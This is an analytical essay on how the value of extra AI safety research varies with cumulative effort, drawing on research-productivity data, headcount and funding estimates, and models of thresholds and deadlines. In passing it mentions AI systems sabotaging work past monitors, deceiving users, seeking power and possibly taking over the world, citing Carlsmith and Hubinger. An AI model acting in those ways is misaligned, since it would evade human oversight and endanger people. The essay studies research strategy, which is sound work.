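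The separation between these communities could also distort the results by making an isolated field look more inventive than it is. Some language-processing researchers complain that newcomers from AI safety rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream research. If a paper reinvents a method without citing the original, later papers that cite both won't lower its disruption score. If it also gives the method a new name, the phrase count will rise, because Milojević's method doesn't merge synonyms.

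Phrase counts also need large samples. Milojević's method needs at least 1,000 phrases, or roughly 300 titles, and works better with ten times as many. Combining several years of AI safety papers would enlarge the sample but could hide rapid changes in what people work on.

Turnover among the most-cited papers might be the easiest of the three to measure, but it would be hard to interpret. Crowding predicts fast turnover in any small field, whether its problems are easy or hard. If AI safety grew tenfold and its turnover slowed, the larger number of papers could explain the change even if the problems had become no harder.

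## From growth rates to the chance of solving a problem

Chip density and crop yields measure the level of a technology, but the value of a safety researcher depends on a change in the chance of catastrophe. Connecting the two requires knowing how a technology's level rises with cumulative effort and how the chance of solving a problem depends on that level. The productivity data are evidence only about the first.

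### From β to a returns curve

In the model Bloom and colleagues used, research productivity falls as a technology improves, at a rate set by the difficulty exponent β. Multiplying productivity by the number of researchers, S, gives the growth rate of the technology measure, A:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

The growth rate is the yearly change in A divided by A. Collecting the A terms on one side and adding up over time turns S into the effort stock, R. If β is above zero, the result is

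A^β = βαR + constant

The constant depends on the technology's starting level, and it matters less as effort accumulates. A is then roughly proportional to R^(1/β), so

ln A ≈ (1/β) ln R + constant

Each doubling of cumulative effort multiplies A by 2^(1/β). That is a factor of 32 for chips, where β is 0.2, but only about 1.2 for the US economy as a whole, where the 2017 working paper put β at 3.4. Doubling chip density therefore takes 15 percent more cumulative effort, while doubling economy-wide productivity requires cumulative effort to grow to more than ten times its previous level.

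When β is small, slight errors in it matter a great deal. For chips, doubling effort would multiply density by 16 if β were 0.25 and by about 100 if it were 0.15. A negative β gives absurd results. Bloom and colleagues estimated −0.9 for cotton under their broad definition of research, which would imply infinite yields after a finite amount of work.

Whether returns look logarithmic depends on what people value. If they value every doubling of A equally, value grows as ln A, and returns to effort are logarithmic for any positive β. If they value every extra unit of A equally, value grows as R^(1/β), which gives chip research steeply increasing returns. Research across the economy would still have diminishing returns, but a tenfold rise in R would cut the value of the next researcher-year to about a fifth, whereas logarithmic returns would cut it to a tenth.

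Bloom and colleagues gave no β for medicine because it would depend on the units, but their medical data allow a rough calculation in units people care about. Research on heart disease saved about as many years of life annually at the end of the period as at the start, while the number of publications grew exponentially, so the total saved was roughly logarithmic in effort. Drug approvals per year roughly tripled while research grew almost 15-fold. If both grew steadily, the total number of approved drugs rose with about the 0.4 power of effort, and a tenfold rise in effort cut the value of the next researcher-year by a factor of about 4. So even within medicine, returns diminished more slowly for drug approvals than for heart disease research, where a logarithm fits.

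The power law linking A to R is also an assumption. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) treats research as a series of draws from a pool of ideas, with people using only the best one found so far. If a few ideas are far better than the rest (a Pareto distribution), the best of K ideas improves as a power of K, as in the formula above. If very good ideas are exponentially rare, the best one improves with ln K, so each doubling of K adds a fixed amount to A instead of multiplying it by a fixed factor. If quality has a ceiling, with ideas spread evenly below it, each doubling of K halves the gap between the best idea and the ceiling.

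Whatever distribution the ideas are drawn from, after K ideas the chance that the next one beats them all is about 1/K, just as the chance that today is the hottest of K similar days is 1/K. The number of improvements therefore grows roughly with ln K, and only their size depends on the distribution. So a count of breakthroughs could look logarithmic even in a field where their value does not grow logarithmically.

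Jones also considers research that combines ingredients into recipes, where each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes. If very good recipes are exponentially rare, the best one improves in proportion to the number of ingredients. Returns would then be linear if each researcher-year added the same number of ingredients. Jones thinks the growing numbers of patents and papers support this version.

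The derivation also assumes that a researcher-year is equally useful no matter how many people work at once. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs. If useful work per year grows with the number of researchers raised to the three-quarter power, as Bloom and colleagues tried, 100 people working for ten years do 1.8 times as much useful work as 1,000 people working for one year, although both add 1,000 researcher-years to R. Allowing for this doesn't change how fast ln A rose with ln R in the past, because we measure that slope from historical records, but it does make the slope a poor guide for a field that expands much faster than the chip industry did.

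### A target at an unknown level

Now suppose that a technology achieves nothing until A reaches a certain level, and that nobody knows what the level is. The chance of success is the probability that the required level is no higher than A. If someone's prior (their belief before work begins) is log-uniform between a lowest and a highest plausible level, the chance of success rises in proportion to ln A, and ln A rises in proportion to ln R:

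chance of success = ln(R/R₀) / (βW)

R₀ is the effort it takes to reach the lowest plausible level, and W is the natural logarithm of the highest plausible level divided by the lowest.

This is logarithmic in R for any positive β. The logarithmic form comes from the prior over the threshold, and the industrial data only help to set the slope.

Differences in β can greatly change the slope, though. Suppose the required level could be anywhere in a thousandfold range. With the β for chips, each doubling of effort adds 50 percentage points to the chance of success, so a fourfold increase covers the whole range. With the β for the US economy, each doubling adds 3 points, and covering the range takes about 16 billion times as much effort.

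The product βW is the width of the range measured in effort instead of technology, so the formula is the same as Cotton-Barratt's for a single problem, with βW in place of w. Someone who already has a view about how much effort a problem needs can use that view directly, without β. Uncertainty about the required level of technology has to be converted first. With the β for chips, a range spanning a factor of 1,000 in technology spans only a factor of 4 in effort, which is far too narrow for Cotton-Barratt's 30 percent rule.

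The curve changes if the prior instead makes the required level equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a maximum. Returns then increase whenever β is below 1. The table compares the two priors. "Full effort" means enough effort to reach the highest plausible level.

| Prior over the required level | β | Chance of success at a tenth of full effort | Chance at half of full effort |
|---|---|---|---|
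| Same probability for every doubling, thousandfold range | 0.2 | 0% | 50% |
| Same probability for every doubling, thousandfold range | 3.4 | 90% | 97% |
| Same probability for every unit, from zero | 0.2 | 0.001% | 3% |
| Same probability for every unit, from zero | 3.4 | 51% | 82% |

With better knowledge of the required level, the chance of success follows an S-curve as effort increases, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that the level is within a factor of two of their best guess, and their beliefs form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If β is 1, the chance of success is 5 percent at half the effort the best guess calls for, 50 percent at that effort and 95 percent at twice as much. With the β for chips, going from 5 to 95 percent takes about a third more effort. With the β for the economy, it takes about 110 times as much, so even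 someone who knows the target well would be very unsure how much work it will take.

AI safety has no agreed A to put into these formulas. A might be the reliability of a monitor that looks for sabotage by an AI system. Going from catching 99 percent of attempts to catching 99.9 percent raises the catch rate by less than 1 percent, but it cuts missed attempts by a factor of ten. A log-uniform prior over the miss rate and a uniform prior over the catch rate would give very different curves for the same research, and we can't tell from productivity data which curve is right.

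### When researchers must solve several problems

Cotton-Barratt's argument about a field of many problems doesn't apply if success requires solving every one of them. Suppose preventing catastrophe requires solutions to three problems. Each might need anything from 100 to 1 million researcher-years, with the same probability for every doubling, and the difficulty of one gives no information about the others. If each gets the same effort, z, the chance of solving all three is the cube of the chance of solving one:

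chance of solving all three = (ln(z/100) / ln 10,000)³

| Researcher-years on each problem | Chance of solving a given problem | Chance of solving all three | Gain in that chance from one more researcher-year, split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 1.6% | 1 in 147,000 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 12.5% | 1 in 368,000 |
| 100,000 | 75% | 42% | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | – |

The four successive tenfold increases above the lower limit of 100 add about 2, 11, 30 and 58 percentage points to the chance of solving the problem. Under logarithmic returns, each would add 25. Someone who measured the gain from the first increase and expected the same from later ones would badly underestimate them.

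At first, even the value of each additional researcher-year rises with effort. In this example, it peaks when effort on each problem reaches about 740 researcher-years, which is e² (about 7.4) times the lower limit. For n problems, the peak is at e^(n−1) times the lower limit. With five problems, returns increase until effort on each reaches about 5,500 researcher-years, and with ten they increase over most of the range.

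This is because progress on one problem is worth more when the others are likely to be solved. Completely solving one of the three problems raises the chance of overall success by only 6 percentage points if each of the other two has a 25 percent chance of being solved, but by 56 points if each has a 75 percent chance.

Dividing effort equally among the three problems is wasteful if researchers can tell when they have solved one, because they could then move to the unsolved ones. The table gives a 1.6 percent chance of solving all three after a total of 3,000 researcher-years. Reassigning researchers could raise that to 5 percent at most, since no problem can get more than the full 3,000.

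The result also depends on the difficulties of the three problems being unrelated. If one underlying obstacle made all three equally hard, they would behave like one problem and returns would be logarithmic again. If solving any one of them were enough, returns would diminish faster than a logarithm. With 1,000 researcher-years spent on each problem, the chance of solving at least one is 58 percent, and the next tenfold increase adds only 30 percentage points.

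### One threshold, several, or a matter of degree

Tractability estimates are often unclear about whether a problem can be partly solved. A reader asked Kwa whether solving 10 percent of a problem per doubling meant raising the chance of a complete solution by 10 percentage points or completing a tenth of a problem that can be solved by degrees. People disagree about which description fits AI safety.

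Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for something close to a single threshold. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that people will face the decisive test of alignment, the "first critical try", without the simple, robust methods that a more mature field would have found. He doesn't claim that any of the difficulties would be impossible to overcome given a century.

*Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that alignment comes in degrees. An imperfectly aligned AI could still lead to excellent results if its makers understood it well enough to build in some tolerance for error. But survival is still mostly all-or-nothing on this view, and an AI that behaves well 95 percent of the time need not lead to an outcome that is 95 percent good.

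The best argument for this view is that safety work cannot be fully tested on weak systems. Researchers can learn a great deal from them, but the first AI powerful enough to put the world past a point of no return will differ from them in many critical ways. Work that handles most of those differences may still not change the outcome, in which case research has little effect on risk until it is nearly complete. A funder with no idea how much work is needed could still use the logarithmic model to express that ignorance.

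Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, examines whether such a threshold has to exist. He places it at the first time an AI could take over the world if it tried, since from then on safety depends on what the AI chooses to do. He thinks people might keep any single AI from reaching that position by keeping power spread out, but that it would be harder to keep groups of AIs from reaching it together. He also points out that people can learn from lesser failures, such as a failed attempt by an AI that gets caught, and that careful work in safer settings made a moon landing possible on the first try.

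Passing one such test might not be enough, because developers could then build more powerful systems. If there were ten tests, each with an independent 95 percent chance of success, the chance of passing them all would be about 60 percent. A method that worked only on the first system would then be worth much less than one that kept working.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, divides alignment into several problems in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Outer alignment is the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that systems behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check. In early 2024 Hubinger described three ways in which inner alignment could fail, with separate chances of catastrophe:

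- 5–10 percent from the initial training on large amounts of text
- 10–15 percent from later training that brings out a harmful persona
- 20–25 percent from training on long tasks in the real world, which could reward seeking power

The reason to treat these as separate problems is that they have different causes, so evidence about one need not apply to another. By late 2025 Hubinger had lowered the figure for initial training to 1–5 percent, because larger models had not developed harmful goals from it. He still considered training on long tasks the most worrying danger and thought developers had barely begun to encounter it.

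The increasing returns in the three-problem example depend both on having several problems and on how likely each one is to cause catastrophe if nobody solves it. Suppose there are three independent dangers, and each solution completely removes one.

| Dangers removed | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if each danger is 10% likely to cause it | Chance if each is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 0.1% |
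| One | 81% | 1% |
| Two | 90% | 10% |
| Three | 100% | 100% |

When each danger is fairly unlikely to be fatal, the benefit of solving one depends little on whether the others are solved, and Cotton-Barratt's model of many problems is a reasonable starting point. Hubinger's figures for inner alignment are much closer to this 10 percent case. A pessimist could accept the same list of problems but think each almost certain to be fatal. Returns would then increase rather than diminish, because nearly all the benefit would come with the last solution.

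Roger Dearnaley is more inclined to see safety as a matter of degree. In *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026), he argues that most safety work is adding one precaution after another, fixing gaps and studying failures until the result is safe enough. He expects AI safety to resemble nuclear or aviation safety more than cryptography, where a single discovery can be decisive. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that models have improved in smaller steps than some people feared, a related reason for optimism because researchers can adjust their methods from one version to the next.

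Suppose safety does consist of layers, each doubling of research effort adds the same number of them, and each layer stops the same share of the dangers that get through the others. Each doubling then cuts the remaining risk by a constant fraction, which is the power-law version of the logarithmic model. But this holds only if the layers fail independently. An AI that can recognise one safety test can probably recognise others like it, so the fifth test may stop far fewer dangers than the first.

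Dearnaley also compares AI safety with other large projects to try to estimate how much work is left. He uses AI models to estimate that steam-engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 researcher-years and that the Apollo program, including the rocketry that led to it, took about 3.5 million. AI safety has had between 3,600 and 27,000 researcher-years so far. He thinks it will probably need more than steam-engine safety and less than Apollo, and guesses that the work is 10 to 20 percent done.

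Taken literally, the guess that 10 to 20 percent of the work is done is too precise to fit a logarithmic model. It implies that cumulative effort must grow five- to tenfold, so the chance of finishing would stay at zero for the next two doublings and then rise to 100 percent in little more than one. Dearnaley warns that the uncertainties are large, and he doesn't rule out that alignment needs a conceptual breakthrough, in which case much of the work so far may have contributed little. Allowing for that possibility widens the range and makes the curve closer to logarithmic.

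The argument for a threshold seems strongest for AI systems that could take over and stop people from correcting mistakes. For weaker systems, small improvements in safety can clearly prevent some harm. It might therefore be reasonable to give some weight to both descriptions. But the records for chips, crops and drugs can't help us choose the weights, because none of those fields had a point of no return.

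### What a deadline adds

Without a deadline, extra work on an all-or-nothing problem mainly brings the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt works this out for a field whose funding grows at a steady rate and whose funders don't react to one extra contribution:

value of one more dollar ≈ B × p / (S × ln(y/z))

B is the yearly benefit of having a solution, S is current yearly spending, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending has risen from z to y. For nuclear fusion, he supposes a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year and a 50 percent chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. An extra dollar then yields roughly $22 of benefits.

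When a problem must be solved by a deadline, the chance of success depends on the total effort by then, not on current yearly spending, but usually nobody knows when the deadline is. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, points out that the value of extra work should then be averaged over the possible deadlines, not calculated from the average deadline. Suppose the field is equally likely to have put in 10,000 or 100,000 researcher-years by the deadline. For a single problem that needs between 100 and 1 million researcher-years, one more has a 1 in 167,000 chance of being decisive, as estimated before work began. Using the average total of 55,000 would give 1 in 507,000. Most of the value comes from the case where the deadline is early and little work has been done.

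Cotton-Barratt used this to compare safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years of the time of writing with work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years after it. He collected guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The median guesses were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that current work would be 1.5 times as relevant if AI came early, and that the field would have ten times as much total effort if AI came late. Multiplying these three numbers makes work on early scenarios about 3.3 times as valuable as work on late ones. The individual guesses varied enough to reverse the result, and a second model, in which work today attracts more work later, favoured the late scenarios by about 1.5 to 1.

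This preference for early scenarios relies on diminishing returns, so it weakens if success requires solving several problems. For a single problem, extra work is worth ten times as much when the final total is a tenth as large. In the example with three problems, it is worth only 2.5 times as much with 1,000 researcher-years on each problem as with 10,000. With five problems, extra work is instead worth 1.6 times as much in the later scenario, because in the early one some problems will probably remain unsolved at the deadline.

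People may also be able to move the deadline. Dearnaley suggests more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, buying time. Suppose the field would have accumulated 10,000 researcher-years of work by the deadline, and that total is growing by 25 percent a year. A one-year delay then adds 2,500 researcher-years, which raises the chance of solving the single problem by 2.4 percentage points. One extra researcher-year raises it by about 0.001 points.

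## Whether a small, young field follows the same curve

The examples so far have used round numbers for the effort stock, R. Most real figures for AI safety come from Stephen McAleese, who lists the organisations in the field, estimates how many people at each work on safety, and adds them up in full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). McAleese published counts in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025).

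| Year | Technical | Non-technical | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 277 (99–558) | 86 (41–203) | Researchers at the listed organisations, plus about 90 others, such as independent researchers and students |
| 2025 | 604 | about 500 | Staff at the listed organisations, including some advocates and government officials |

Technical work means machine learning or conceptual research aimed at safety, and non-technical work is mostly policy and governance. The 2022 ranges are wide partly because McAleese added up the lowest plausible figure for every organisation, then did the same with the highest. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023) adjusted the same data slightly and got averages of 267 technical and 81 non-technical workers, with ranges nearly as wide.

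Much of the apparent growth in non-technical work comes from a broader definition of that work. In 2022, readers persuaded McAleese to cut the figure for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, from 10 people to 4, because few of its staff focused on catastrophic risk. The 2025 list includes 25 people at the centre and 50 at the European AI Office, a regulator.

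The technical figures are more consistent, but they probably miss many people. A university researcher commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the 2025 count objected that it covers staff at AI safety organisations but omits academics who do the same work without calling it AI safety. McAleese agreed. Another reader noticed that each new count had raised the figures for earlier years, and inferred that the true number in 2025 might be 1.5 to 2 times the published figure.

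McAleese estimates that technical staff have grown by 21 percent a year, which would bring them to about 730 in 2026. The 2022 post put growth at 28 percent. The estimates differ partly because the method changed. The older model assumed that each organisation grew steadily from zero, while the newer one assigns each organisation its present staff from the day it opened. The newer model therefore gives about 50 technical researchers in 2015, but a reader who was in the field then remembers 30 at most.

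### A rough effort stock

The founding dates on McAleese's list allow a rough estimate of R. If every technical organisation had its latest staff count from the middle of its founding year, the field had accumulated about 3,200 researcher-years by the end of 2025. Google DeepMind accounts for 465 of them, because this method gives it 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. If each organisation instead grew steadily from nothing, the total is 1,600.

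Adding about 700 researcher-years for 2026 brings the range to between 2,300 and 3,900. If the list misses half the field, the range becomes 4,600 to 7,800. Non-technical work up to 2025 would add between 1,300 and 2,600 by the same two methods. Hazem's career calculator used 15,000 for the whole field, and Dearnaley's range went up to 27,000. With the same k, someone who chose 2,300 would value the next researcher-year almost 12 times as highly as someone who chose 27,000.

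Funding is growing faster than staff. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by a grantmaking platform, lists philanthropic funders with their giving in 2025 and their expected giving in 2026. The figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving that also covers other catastrophic risks, and some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. The list excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. According to an earlier version of the bulletin, the big funders other than OpenAI's foundation had been in the field for a long time, so the increase reflects decisions by a few established donors more than the arrival of new ones.

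Counting dollars instead of people can change R a great deal. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to contain misbehaving AI systems, has 10 people on McAleese's 2025 list. Coefficient Giving has since given it more than $70 million over two years, which would pay for 70 researchers at $500,000 per person per year. Redwood might be growing very fast or spending heavily on computing. Bloom and colleagues' method divides spending by salaries, so it would count the money as extra researchers in either case.

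The mismatch between money and people also affects how much an extra researcher contributes. A commenter from 80,000 Hours suggested measuring effort as the square root of funding multiplied by the square root of talent. If funding rises 3.3-fold and staff grow by 21 percent, effort doubles, and an extra researcher adds about 64 percent more to it than before. The exponents are only a suggestion, but they illustrate how an extra researcher could contribute more even as the number of researchers grows.

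### Why there is no matching record of results

Nobody can plot AI safety's research inputs against results as Bloom and colleagues did for chips. The catastrophe that safety researchers want to prevent hasn't happened, so another year without it doesn't show how much their work has lowered its probability. Researchers also disagree about which partial results matter, so the field has no agreed measure comparable to transistors per chip.

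Publications are the nearest substitute. A reply in the comments on McAleese's 2022 post cites a paper that counted Alignment Forum posts and alignment preprints, which rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. If the number of researchers grew by 28 percent a year, it rose 3.4-fold over the same period, so publications per researcher rose almost sixfold. That would be evidence of steeply increasing returns if the count captured the same share of researchers' work throughout. However, the Alignment Forum opened only in 2018, and its posts grew much faster than preprints did. It gave people who had previously shared their ideas in conversation or on other websites a place to publish that the paper counted.

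McAleese tried to predict how output would grow with the field, using Lotka's law, a formula for how many people in a field publish a given number of articles:

number of people who publish X articles = C / X^n

C is the number of people who publish only once, and n sets how quickly the number of people falls as publications per person rise. On the Alignment Forum, C was 80 and n was about 2.3, so about 16 people published two posts and 6 published three. Doubling C doubles all these numbers, and McAleese concluded that total output grows in proportion to the number of researchers. That conclusion assumes n stays fixed, but the data cover a single six-month period, so they can't show whether it does as a field grows. McAleese also warns that more posts need not mean faster progress.

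### Start-up costs

There is no record of results yet, so the shape of the early curve is open to argument. The logarithmic model makes the first researchers the most valuable. Saulius Simcikas disputes this in *A cause can be too neglected*. Simcikas had studied causes such as the treatment of baitfish, and at first thought it an advantage that almost nobody worked on them. But the first people to take up a cause, Simcikas argues, have to build up knowledge without experienced colleagues to teach them and raise money from donors who have never heard of the problem. By contrast, someone who wants to support suicide hotlines can give to an organisation that already runs them well.

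AI safety needed similar groundwork. People had to build the first tools, persuade the first funders and train the people who now mentor newcomers. If the first 1,000 researcher-years go into such groundwork, and only later work brings logarithmic returns, the next researcher-year is worth k/(R − 1,000) instead of k/R. At a stock of 2,000 researcher-years, that is twice the standard figure. At 3,000 it is 50 percent more, and at 11,000 only 10 percent more. So the usual formula undervalues new researchers for a while after a field finishes its groundwork.

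*Concave and convex altruism* (2022) distinguishes a fixed cost from increasing returns in the strict sense. A photographer has to travel and set up equipment before taking any pictures. The average effort per picture then falls with each one taken, even if every extra picture takes the same effort. In other projects, each unit of effort achieves more than the one before, perhaps because a larger staff can specialise. Many projects follow an S-curve, like a mine where the gold lies deep. The miners find almost nothing while they dig through rock, then a great deal, then less as the richest ore runs out. A donor who always gave to whichever project gained most from the next dollar would never fund such a mine, because the early digging yields almost nothing.

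Early increasing returns change the value of an extra AI safety researcher mainly when the field might not finish its groundwork before someone builds a system that could cause catastrophe. Suppose the field finishes with time to spare. It puts in 10,000 researcher-years before anyone builds such a system, and the first 1,000 go into groundwork. An extra researcher-year of groundwork lets everyone else start on the main problem slightly sooner, so it raises the total work on that problem from 9,000 to 9,001 researcher-years. An extra researcher-year at the end has the same effect.

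Carl Shulman pointed out in a comment on *Concave and convex altruism* that expected returns diminish when nobody knows how much groundwork a field needs. If the groundwork could take anything from 100 to 10,000 researcher-years, with equal probability for each doubling in that range, each doubling of effort adds about 15 percentage points to the chance of completing it. This applies Cotton-Barratt's argument about problems of unknown difficulty to the groundwork for solving them. An S-curve is therefore the right model only if we know roughly where its steep part begins.

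### Whether newcomers can find the best problems

*Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising the 80,000 Hours framework, gives a different reason to expect increasing returns. People may have to do a lot of groundwork before they can tell which problems are easy, or before they can solve the easy ones. This fits a preparadigmatic field well. A new researcher can do little with a general worry that AI systems might deceive their users. But once someone has designed an experiment in which a model can deceive people and sometimes does, many others can vary the experiment, look for causes and test remedies.

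One reply is that researchers use up the easy results first even in a confused field. If they work on every problem at once, they still solve the easiest ones first, as in Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet.

That reply works for difficulty but not for value. A commenter on *Against neglectedness* argued that returns diminish even when people choose projects at random, because as more people join, they will use up the best projects by chance. The commenter added that this holds only for a newcomer who can choose better than chance. Suppose 10 of 100 possible projects are valuable, and nobody can tell which. Each new project has a 10 percent chance of being valuable no matter how many people have already tried, so returns are linear until the projects run out.

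Suppose one newcomer can recognise the valuable projects while everyone else is still guessing. After the others have tried 90 of the 100, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one valuable project remains. For this newcomer, returns hardly diminish until the field has tried almost all the projects.

A young field may run out of easy results long before it runs out of important ones. Important work can remain undone even in an old field. *Against neglectedness* cites Wikipedia's list of UK-based animal charities, where only 4 of 76 appeared to focus on factory farming. Researchers who learn to recognise valuable work could therefore become more productive as the field grows, at least for a time.

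Supporters of diminishing returns can reply that early work is valuable for what it reveals. Suppose 50 researcher-years are enough to test an approach that would otherwise take 1,000 more, and the test has an even chance of showing that the approach can't work. The test then saves 500 researcher-years on average, ten times what it uses. Such information is usually most valuable at the beginning, when people know least. Simcikas accepts that its value can outweigh start-up costs, and its value is why 80,000 Hours is unsure whether returns increase even at a very small scale.

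The answer depends on whether tests give clear results. A failed AI safety experiment may leave open whether the idea was wrong, the researchers applied it badly, or the model was too weak for the idea to matter. Funders who can't tell which of these happened won't save the 1,000 researcher-years.

A field's size may be evidence about its returns. In the discussion of *Against neglectedness*, its author observed that if people sensibly choose the best problems within a field, they should also choose the best fields, so a crowded field might be crowded because work there is productive. By the same reasoning, a tiny field might be tiny because capable people looked at it and saw no way to make progress. This argument is weak for AI safety, since many people stayed away because they didn't believe in the danger, and their disbelief is little evidence of how hard the danger is to reduce.

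### Organisations and whole fields

80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole problems. Suppose a research group works best with 20 people. A group of 5 then gains more from each new colleague than from the one before. But a field of 600 people can form 30 groups of that size, and a 31st would add no more than each of the others. So increasing returns within each group don't give the field increasing returns, provided that people sort themselves into groups of about the right size.

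Businesses have a strong reason to grow to an efficient size, because a firm that can lower its costs by growing will take customers from its rivals. Nonprofits face less of this pressure, because donors can't easily see which ones would do better with more staff. About two-thirds of the technical organisations on McAleese's 2025 list had fewer than ten people, and more than three-quarters opened in 2021 or later. Some kinds of research suit small groups, but when a field grows by founding new organisations, each one incurs many of the same start-up costs.

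Specialties within AI safety can be very small too. In McAleese's categories, about 120 people in 2025 worked at organisations devoted mainly to interpretability (understanding what happens inside AI models), and only 11 worked at organisations devoted mainly to AI control (preventing a system from doing harm even if it is trying to). More people than this worked on control, because each organisation appears in just one category. A specialty that small may still lack basic tools and mentors.

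The same is less plausible for the whole field. One reader of Simcikas's essay placed AI research at the far left of the curve, where papers only inform other papers, because nobody was yet building anything like a dangerous AI. By 2025, METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute together had about 100 people working on evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. AI safety also has training programs, specialised funders and dozens of employers, so much of the groundwork that Simcikas describes is already done. The better argument for increasing returns today is that researchers may still be learning which problems matter.

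### Fields that left no record

Cotton-Barratt's law doesn't cover the beginning of a field, so records of other fields' early years would help to settle the question. But the data on chips and crops start too late. Such data also omit fields that people stopped working on.

Research productivity data mostly leave out fields that stalled. After two chemists announced in 1989 that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature, laboratories around the world tried to reproduce it, and nearly all of them soon gave up. Cold fusion therefore has no fifty-year series of yearly improvements from which to calculate β. Bloom and colleagues' data on firms have a similar gap, since the 469 firms with three decades of data include only companies that survived that long.

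Data from mature fields also leave out quick successes. *Against neglectedness* points out that a small problem with several people working on it soon gets solved, so the problems that last tend to be large. Leaving out failures makes research look more dependable than it is, while leaving out quick successes makes it look slower. We can't tell which omission matters more without a list of the fields that people started.

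Selection can also affect the curve within a surviving field. Funders tend to expand research that is going well and abandon research that isn't, so records rarely show effort doubling several times without result. Someone looking only at these records could conclude that every doubling brings progress, when the progress partly caused the doubling. AI safety funders, by contrast, may keep spending more because the danger is growing, even if earlier spending achieved little.

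McAleese's comparisons with other projects have the same weakness. In reply to a reader, McAleese concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on major technical problems, citing the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine (about 2,000 researchers), the Human Genome Project and the particle physics laboratory CERN (about 3,000 each), and the ITER fusion experiment (about 2,000 scientists and engineers). The figures came from ChatGPT with web search. Every project on the list either succeeded or is still running, so the list can't show how often projects of that size fail.

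The count of AI safety organisations may leave out some that closed. Only 3 of the 69 technical organisations in the table had closed by 2025. McAleese found organisations with online searches and an AI research tool, which probably turn up active organisations more easily than ones that shut down years ago. If so, R is missing some early effort, probably the effort that achieved least.

The few records that cover a field's early years don't settle whether young fields follow the same curve. Wagner-Döbler found a square-root curve for the early phases of disciplines, which modestly supports the view that returns diminish slowly at first, but not that they increase. The early rise in cancer research productivity is only weak evidence of increasing returns, because that field was no longer young. Wagner-Döbler's disciplines also survived long enough to be studied, so they can't show how typical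 their early years were.

### Measurements that could separate the explanations

The shape of AI safety's curve would be easier to find than k, because it requires only the relative value of different years' work. A panel of researchers could read a random sample of safety research from each of the past ten years, with the dates removed, and compare how much the pieces had contributed. Adding up the ratings, weighted by how much research came out each year, would give a series to set against the effort stock. If the stock grows by 21 percent a year, different curves predict very different results:

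| Returns to the effort stock | Yearly growth in the total value of new work | Value of a year's work after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | None | Unchanged |
| Square root | 10% | 1.6 times as much |
| Linear | 21% | 2.6 times as much |
| Increasing (effort to the power 1.5) | 33% | 4.2 times as much |

The curves differ enough that even noisy ratings might rule out one or two. The panel would have to credit tools and experiments with part of the later work that relied on them, or it would undervalue the groundwork on which the case for increasing returns depends. It might also undervalue recent papers whose importance wasn't clear yet, which would make returns seem to diminish faster than they do. Rating the same papers again a few years later would show how large that error was.

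Comparing specialties would provide a separate test of the logarithmic model. If control and interpretability were equally important and tractable, and past effort on each were proportional to McAleese's staff counts, the model implies that the next researcher would be about 11 times as valuable in control as in interpretability. If control still lacked tools and mentors, the difference would be smaller or might reverse. A simple comparison would be weak evidence, though, because the two problems are not equally important or tractable. Funders could instead choose at random which of several small specialties to expand first, then compare how much the ratings of each specialty's work changed.

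The increase in funding in 2026 offers another opportunity to measure returns, but the result would depend on when they were measured. *Concave and convex altruism* notes that returns usually diminish faster in the short run, when an organisation has more money but the same staff. Experienced mentors take years to train, so after one year, three times the money would probably have produced much less than three times the research, even if the field had increasing returns over a decade.

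## When safety research becomes obsolete

So far, a researcher-year from 2010 has counted the same as one from 2025 in the effort stock. That assumes old work stays useful, which it may not, because the problem of AI safety changes. Developers can change how they build AI systems in ways that make existing safety methods stop working. Systems also become more capable, so safety methods that were once good enough may no longer be.

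Such changes can be fast. In March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *Broad Timelines* that nine years earlier there had been no large language models and no transformers, the type of neural network behind them.

### What happened to earlier research

Some of the oldest AI safety research is agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. Much of it predates large language models. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used AI models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, mainly to study how researchers treat racial harm. They found that agent foundations fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025.

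Those percentages work out at about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025. Theorists published about as much as before, while safety papers as a whole grew from 34 to 1,282. So the theory did not disappear, but almost none of the field's growth went into it. (The count also misses theory that people post on forums.)

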